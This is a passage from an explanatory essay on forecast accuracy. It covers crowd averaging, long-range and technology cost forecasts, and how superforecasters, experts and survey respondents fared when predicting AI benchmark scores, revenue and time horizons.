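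variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging 100 forecasts removes 99% of the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts leaves 55% of the variance, averaging 100 leaves 50.5%, and averaging a million still leaves about half. At that correlation, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

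Forecasters' errors correlate when they read the same newspapers, trust the same model or talk to each other. A crowd of AI researchers who follow the same few benchmarks could therefore be much less accurate than its size suggests. Adding people who think differently lowers the correlation, r, and can help more than adding people who think alike.

Averaging does nothing about a bias that everyone shares. If all the forecasters err by b in the same direction, on top of their other errors, then

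expected squared error = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Suppose 100 people forecast a candidate's share of the vote. They all lean three percentage points too high, and each also has a random error of about four points. One person's typical error is √(9 + 16) = 5 points. The average of all 100 will typically be wrong by 3.0 points if the random errors are independent and by 4.1 if they correlate at 0.5. Making the crowd larger or more varied cannot bring the typical error below three points unless someone corrects the shared bias.

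Data from the IARPA tournament are consistent with this. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging can also introduce error, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. When the right answer is close to 0%, noise can push forecasts up much further than down, so the average ends up too close to 50%.

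Simple averages also lose information. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each finds a separate clue that alone would justify a forecast of 70%. Their average forecast is 70%, but someone who had both clues and knew they were independent would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and forecast about 84%. Averaging treats any disagreement or difference in knowledge as noise. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, and statistical methods that estimate how much each person knows can recover some of the lost information. Satopää and colleagues found that such methods reduced bias and noise and also made better use of scattered information.

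### How accuracy falls with distance

Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. Data on longer forecasts are much scarcer, because researchers have to collect the forecasts and then wait for the outcomes. In 1988 and 1997, as a side project to *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked two small groups about events up to 25 years away. He was able to score their answers in 2022.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession or a dispute between states. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the topic. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a rule that always predicts the base rate, which is the share of such events that happened within each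 period. The rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
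| Border changes | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse with distance partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for everyone. Comparing the forecasters' scores with the base-rate rule's is therefore fairer. On borders, the forecasters' scores were about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' score was two-thirds lower than the rule's at ten years and half lower at 25. Their advantage shrank on both topics, but at very different speeds.

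Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no clear difference to forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the engineering needed to build a bomb follows from well-understood science, while the causes of secession do not. They also note that a sceptic would say the nuclear experts' views happened to suit that period.

The sceptic has a reasonable case, because the 25-year nuclear scores rest on 42 questions and the event in question happened in only five cases. Pakistan and North Korea account for four of the five because both groups answered questions about them. Participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing matters, and they concede that whatever accuracy they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They present the study as proof that long-range forecasting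 skill can exist, and warn against sweeping conclusions.

Averaging helped most at 25 years, where forecasters' disagreements seemed to be largely noise. But the forecasters also made an error that averaging could not remove. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 67% over 25 years. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years gave it a lower chance over longer periods than a constant risk implies. They seem to have stayed too close to their first number. A person who expected the risk to fall could reasonably go lower, but Tetlock and colleagues think the period they studied does not support that defence.

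The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2007. Experts on proliferation gave an average of 5%, and the others 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). A good record from uneventful years may show only that the forecaster was right to expect nothing unusual in those years.

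### Forecasts of social change

Forecasting can be hard even over short periods. In 2023 Igor Grossmann and colleagues published the results of two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast changes in American society, month by month, for up to a year. The topics included political polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias, all of which social scientists study, and the organisers gave every team the historical data. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical models, such as one that continued a straight line or assumed that nothing would change, and no better than the pooled guesses of members of the public.

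Teams with expertise in the particular subject were more accurate, as were those that used simpler models and relied on past data. The average result therefore shows that knowing why people hold their attitudes does not necessarily tell anyone how those attitudes will change over the next year, not that expertise is useless. The teams were also forecasting during the pandemic, which probably made the task harder.

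A good theory can be useful even if it forecasts no better than a trend line. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, researchers used a theory of moral opinion to forecast Americans' answers to 60 survey questions in 2021. The theory's mean squared error was 29.7, compared with 32.7 for a simple benchmark, so it had some predictive value. Extending past trends also gave an error of 29.7, so the theory wasn't needed for the forecast itself, though it might still help explain when a trend will change.

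These results weaken the claim that nothing can correct errors in human judgement. Training, teamwork and averaging all made forecasts more accurate, and some people forecast well year after year. But researchers have measured this skill mainly over months and, on some subjects, a few years. The evidence here on forecasts of ten or more years ahead comes from a few dozen people who answered questions about things that rarely change. AI changes quickly and has no long record of similar events to supply a base rate, so superforecasters who succeed in geopolitics may not succeed with AI.

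## How well were earlier technologies forecast?

AI forecasts have a short record, but forecasts of other technologies go back more than a century. Several researchers have collected old predictions about machines, medicine and weapons and counted how many came true. The success rates they found for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%, partly because they defined success differently.

### What the scorings found

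Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists predicted their own fields no better than other people did, and general technical expertise helped slightly at most. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share of correct predictions varied by field, from 18% for housing to 78% for the best of the 18 fields.

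In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged the list for Albright (2002), *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, and rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, so Kahn and Wiener had been far too confident. They did best on computers and communication, where about 80% of their forecasts were correct, compared with below about 50% in every other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities were rising.

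*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts that gave a date. A forecast counted as successful if the error was no more than 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. For example, a forecast made in 1980 about the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1994 and 2006. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them a larger error in years.

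Fye and colleagues examined nine features of each forecast and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast was made had a significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related 2012 report, in which methods that extended measured trends predicted timing better than those that relied on opinion.

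Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy in their own study. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from works by five authors of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted as existing if a system had been tested anywhere in the world, even if no army had used it in battle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts averaged 0.76. Those about sensing, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

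Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may come from the scoring rules. If a 1995 forecast said that armies would have a certain kind of drone by 2020, and the drone was ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, because they asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong, because they would accept an arrival date no earlier than 2012. Kott and Perconti's rule penalises forecasters who expect a technology too soon, but rarely those who expect it too late.

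Whatever the rule, forecasts about information technology were the more accurate ones. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not tell why from their data. AI is information technology too, but if Albright is right that these forecasts succeeded because they followed steady trends, a forecast about AI that isn't based on such a trend would not share the advantage.

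### Why hit rates are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) reviewed this literature for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He concluded that little can be learned from past forecasting exercises about how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead. The studies by Albright, Fye and Kott all have many of the weaknesses he lists.

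Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another forecast from 1964 predicted "high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might mean a chess computer or something far more general.

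When a forecast is vague, hindsight can influence how people judge it. Someone who uses the internet every day can easily read it into the 1964 forecast, although the forecasters may have imagined something quite different. Kott and Perconti's judges had to guess what a forecaster had meant two or three decades earlier, and they already knew what had happened since. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a weapon might be possible by 2020 given enough progress in research was scored as a claim that it would be available.

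People also remember old forecasts selectively. Muehlhauser observes that believers in long-range forecasting cite a few prescient examples and sceptics cite a few that failed badly. In 2014 the press widely praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for that year, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had scored them systematically. The blog Cold Takes discusses a later count of predictions by three science-fiction writers, most of them for 30 or more years ahead. Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. The blog calls this record "fine" because many of the predictions were detailed and far from obvious. However, all three writers are famous, and writers whose predictions looked sillier may have gone out of print.

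A high hit rate may mean only that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser points out that for most old forecasts, nobody can reconstruct how well a simple method would have done on the same questions. A small study cited by Kott and Perconti allows a rough comparison. In 1981, researchers took 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Coin tosses would do at least that well only about 5% of the time. But someone who assumed that most proposed reforms fail might also have done better than chance.

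Old forecasts rarely come with probabilities either, so researchers can't work out a Brier score or check calibration.

Finally, these hit rates leave out technologies that nobody predicted, so all 81 of Kott and Perconti's forecasts could have come true even if they missed the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from a predicted one that never arrived.

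These problems weaken the case for both pessimism and optimism. Fye and colleagues' 14% figure does not show that long-range forecasting is impossible, because many of the forecasters may have put little effort into accuracy. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent exercises seldom included a plan to check the results.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasters in Fye and colleagues' sample were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. If exponential growth bias were the main cause of their errors, most of them should have expected it too late.

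Energy cost forecasts have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculate in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, recent studies found that many projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic. By contrast, forecasters of nuclear power in the United States predicted for several decades that plants would cost only about a third of what they eventually did.

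Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, has also arrived later than its makers promised. In 2017 the Californian company Hampton Creek announced that it would be selling cultured meat by the end of 2018. It made its first sale in December 2020, at a restaurant in Singapore. Companies that need investors have a reason to name early dates, so such missed dates may be due more to salesmanship than to any limit on human reasoning.

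### Extending a trend with error bars

Farmer and Lafond asked how accurately a technology's cost can be forecast from its past costs alone. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. On a logarithmic scale, a constant drift corresponds to the cost falling by a constant percentage. The shocks accumulate, so after an unexpected rise in cost, the next year starts from the higher level.

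To forecast, one takes the average yearly change over the past m years and assumes that it will continue for another t years. This can go wrong because of shocks still to come. If each shock has variance s² and they are independent, t of them together have variance t·s². The forecast can also go wrong because the forecaster has estimated the drift from only m yearly changes, and the average of m changes has variance s²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so after t years it is t times as large, and its variance is t² times as large. The past shocks that distorted the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add up:

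error variance = s²(t + t²/m).

For example, if s = 0.5 and the forecast is for five years ahead, the variance with 30 years of data is 0.25 × (5 + 25/30), or about 1.46. Its square root is 1.21, so the true cost will typically differ from the forecast by a factor of about e^1.21, or 3.3, in either direction. With only three years of data, the factor is about 6.

In practice the forecaster must estimate s from the same data, so Farmer and Lafond's fuller formula multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With 30 years of data, this raises the factor only from 3.3 to 3.5. With four years it triples the variance, and with three it makes the variance infinite, because three yearly changes may happen to be almost equal, and the forecaster will then conclude that the technology has almost no noise. The factor of 6 therefore applies only to someone who already knows s from another source.

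The noise differs greatly between technologies. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and noise. The last column applies the simple formula to a five-year forecast, as if every technology had 30 years of data.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | s | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.8 |
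| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 7.4 |

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the faster a technology improved, the more its progress fluctuated around its trend. They had no reason to expect this, and they suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. If AI follows the same pattern, its fast progress is a reason for wide error bars on forecasts.

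They tested the method on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and household appliances. For each one, they pretended to be at a past date, made a forecast using only the five most recent yearly changes, and compared it with what happened next. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with distance at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their model matched the errors well at nearly every distance. The same allowance raises the factor in the 30-year example from 3.3 to about 4.9. However, they chose the strength of this effect to fit the errors, and they got a much smaller value when they estimated it from the individual technologies.

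Forecasts improved as the researchers used more past data, up to 16 years, the most they could test properly. This suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable, because older data would otherwise have made the forecasts worse. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the method useless. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

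The test may make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies would keep improving. Technologies that failed early are also less likely to have left a long series of prices.

Even so, they could attach a probability to a forecast and support that probability with evidence. Using data up to 2013, they forecast that solar panels would probably keep getting cheaper by about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

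Another way to extend the trend is Wright's law, which relates cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts, though they were only slightly better than the time trend's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods nearly always err in the same direction and by similar amounts. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) explains that the two laws are equivalent when production grows exponentially, as it usually does. The difference matters for policy because under Wright's law a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, but past costs alone can rarely show which law is right.

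Farmer and Lafond expected data on production, research spending and patents to improve the forecasts, but more data can also make forecasts worse. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) used four measures of past progress to predict whether the best performance in various technologies would advance in a given year. Adding twenty measures of the products on the market reduced accuracy in most of the 19 test years and made the model overconfident when it gave an advance a high probability.

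### Experts against models

In 2021 Jing Meng and three colleagues published *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, which covered six energy technologies. They compared the costs that experts had predicted in surveys with the predictions of four models that extended past trends over time or production. They checked both against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the predictions were made.

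The models did better than the experts. Each forecast gave a range meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* found that the models' middle estimates were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 were again mostly narrower than the models'. Such overconfidence is common. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that many reviews of past forecasts have found true values falling outside experts' ranges too often.

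But the models were also too pessimistic. Both they and the experts overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways no model could have learned from earlier data. For onshore wind, Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that costs had recently fallen by 35–46% each time production doubled, two to four times the long-term rate. Most of the experts the laboratory surveyed in 2015 did not predict this faster decline, and neither would anyone who had extended the long-term trend.

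The same forces affected all six technologies, so the study provides less evidence than six independent tests would. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models generally forecast better than experts. In a period when progress slowed unexpectedly, the experts' higher cost estimates might have been closer to the actual costs.

Experts are also often the only source for a technology too new to have a price history. The choice of model matters most for such technologies. *The structure of technological learning* found that, for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, equally defensible models gave very different cost projections from the same assumed rate of learning. Experts may be more useful if researchers ask them about a technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts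 rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be altered for each customer. Researchers then look up how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

### Breakthroughs and social effects

A technology that does not exist yet has no cost curve to extend, and people have been much worse at predicting breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as coming breakthroughs and found that they had done poorly, probably because the magazine paid too much attention to scientific discoveries. The paper recommends watching for components that are already improving rapidly, as computer chips did for decades.

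Human-level AI was a breakthrough of this kind in 2012, when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the dates that people had predicted for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts their finding that a great many predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Any such prediction made before 1987 had already failed by the time of the study. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that AI experts tend to predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives. So the hope of living to see AI does not seem to explain the dates. Selection might explain some of them, since a person who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to publish a date. The predictions predate the time horizons that forecasters now extrapolate, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of today's forecasts.

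Wise found that Americans predicted the social effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technical changes themselves. This is to be expected, because a forecaster of effects has to be right about both the technology and what people will do with it. Someone with an independent 50% chance of getting each part right will get both right only a quarter of the time.

The record therefore supports some kinds of AI forecast much better than others. Computing costs have been tracked for decades, so a forecaster can extend the trend and justify the width of the error bars. METR's time horizon is also measured, but the series is short and its growth rate has already changed once, so its error bars should be much wider. Forecasters have no comparable way to estimate their likely error when they predict the year human-level AI will arrive or its effect on jobs.

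## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Since 2021, several groups have made numerical forecasts with deadlines on near-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores. Many of those deadlines have passed, so these forecasts can be scored, unlike forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, which nobody can score yet. The table lists the main results, which come from the blog Planned Obsolescence, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the research group Epoch AI, and the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). "Revenue" means annualised revenue, a company's current income expressed as a yearly rate.

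| Question | Forecast made | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (school competition problems), June 2022 | 2021 | Superforecasters | 13% | 50% |
| Best score on MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | Superforecasters | 57% | 68% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | 2.3% chance; 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
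| RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Followers of AI Digest | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Followers of AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Followers of AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Followers of AI Digest | 62% | 82% |
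| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Followers of AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Followers of AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Followers of AI Digest | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Share of work done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 2025 | Expert panel | 4% | 5.7% |
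| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | 2025 | Authors of *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

### The first contests

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind predicted the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks a year later. When MATH was released about six months before the contest, the best model answered about 7% of its questions correctly, and its creators wrote that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. According to Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%. Steinhardt's own guess for MATH had been even lower, although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did.

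He did much better the next year. In mid-2022 he forecast the scores for July 2023, this time giving probabilities for a range of results. The MATH score came in at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both near the middle of what he expected. Two results are too few to show that he was well calibrated, but he had corrected most of his error within a year.

Researchers have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. Their answers were reasonably well calibrated, but games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming more quickly. Researchers did worse in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily googled questions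 better than an expert, but language models could do both within months.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of these forecasting skills began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Over several months, they forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had answers.

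Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the MATH score that language models later reached, 7.2% to the MMLU score and 20.1% to the score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. With the mathematics olympiad included, the average probability was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Treating each outcome as a yes-or-no question gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

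These four misses are closer to a single miss than to four separate ones, because better language models lay behind all four outcomes. A forecaster who failed to foresee that improvement would probably get all four wrong. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they always occurred together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the figure for the least likely outcome. That is still a serious error, but it reflects far less badly on the forecasters.

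On climate technology, the same people expected too much progress. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

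Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts in their own fields. The most and least accurate participant groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, comparable to ranking in the bottom 3% of a class.

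Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that always forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median perhaps beat the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Their average success therefore doesn't reliably show how well they would forecast AI. On the olympiad question, for example, a rule that always forecasts no change would have ruled out the gold medal.

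Some of the tournament's most informative AI questions will not resolve until 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI with human-level ability across the board. Both groups also predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost $100–180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence forecast that a run would pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's full report found that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion. If the low estimate turns out wrong, discussion will have made the experts' forecast worse.

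### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and most respondents found it through the website's newsletter or posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of these had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, which is much sooner than most researchers expected.

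Respondents' median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and some had forecast scores near the top of the scale because they had noted that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing.

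The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median was correct because the two errors roughly cancelled out. If AI Digest had opened the survey a month later, its respondents would probably have been too optimistic.

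Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, and the average over the five benchmarks was about 81%, very close to the ideal of 80%. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. Only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

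The survey's worst forecast was for revenue, partly because its starting point was out of date. The survey gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but that total used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the newer figure would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

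Respondents did no better than chance when they predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for models' ability to act on their own from low to medium, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, about what always answering 50% would get. Three questions are a very small sample, and the answers depended on the company's decisions about its own safety rules as well as on what its models could do.

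### Why the survey came closer

The survey's forecasters looked about a year ahead, while the tournament's had to look up to three years ahead. Errors usually grow with the length of the forecast, so this probably explains some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the superforecasters in Steinhardt's first contest also looked only a year ahead and missed badly.

In 2021 forecasters had almost no history of MATH scores from which to extend a trend. Language models had already outperformed humans on several earlier benchmarks, but MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose only very slowly as models grew, which gave forecasters a reason to expect slow progress. By the end of 2024 forecasters had seen scores on MATH and MMLU rise much faster than predicted, and AI Digest told them the latest score on each benchmark. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on AI's effects in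 the wider world partly because there was less good data to extrapolate. FrontierMath doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was only weeks old when the survey opened and so had little history to extrapolate either.

The survey also attracted people who expected AI to advance quickly. Such people will look skilled in a period of fast progress even if they would have made the same forecasts in a period of slow progress. But respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were, on average, slightly less accurate about benchmarks than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are a poor sign of human-level AI. Following the field closely may still have helped respondents make accurate forecasts.

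Nobody assigned people at random to these contests, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. A fair test would give superforecasters and AI enthusiasts the same data and ask them the same questions on the same day.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One project comes close to that test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

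Most of the panel's questions ask about 2030 or 2040, but AI has already passed some of the thresholds. The median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts thought it would reach 90% by then. Todd puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026. That was well above most other panellists' forecasts, but AI had reached 53% a year early.

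The panel also forecast METR's time horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, rather than 50%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to Todd, a model had already reached three hours in April, though METR did not add it to its chart until 8 May.

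The typical panellist expected exponential growth, but at an out-of-date rate. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which was the average rate from 2019 to 2025. The more recent rate, a doubling every four months, would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found the same problem in a mechanical forecast. A trend fitted to leading models from before the era of coding agents was too low for all eight later ones, and the typical model's horizon was 3.6 times what the trend predicted.

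The panel's forecast of AI use at work looks like another underestimate, but it started from a doubtful number. In the survey, panellists were given an estimate that AI assisted with 2% of American work hours in late 2024, and most expected that to reach 4% by the end of 2025. Murphy and colleagues later replaced the 2% with 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. If 4.1% is right and comparable with the 5.7% that Todd reports for the end of 2025, use grew by about 40%. In that case, the panellists overestimated growth by expecting use to double, even though their 4% forecast was too low.

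### Todd's comparison

Todd's October 2026 article compares these groups over the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The time-horizon question is a partial exception to this ranking, because the superforecasters' median forecast was slightly higher than the experts'.

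He also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had published an argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks that about three of the article's projections for the end of 2026 were on track and that three or four were too slow. Three of the formal forecasts he made on the expert panel were within the ranges he had given, and two were outside them, both far too low. One of the three within range, that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, may still prove too high.

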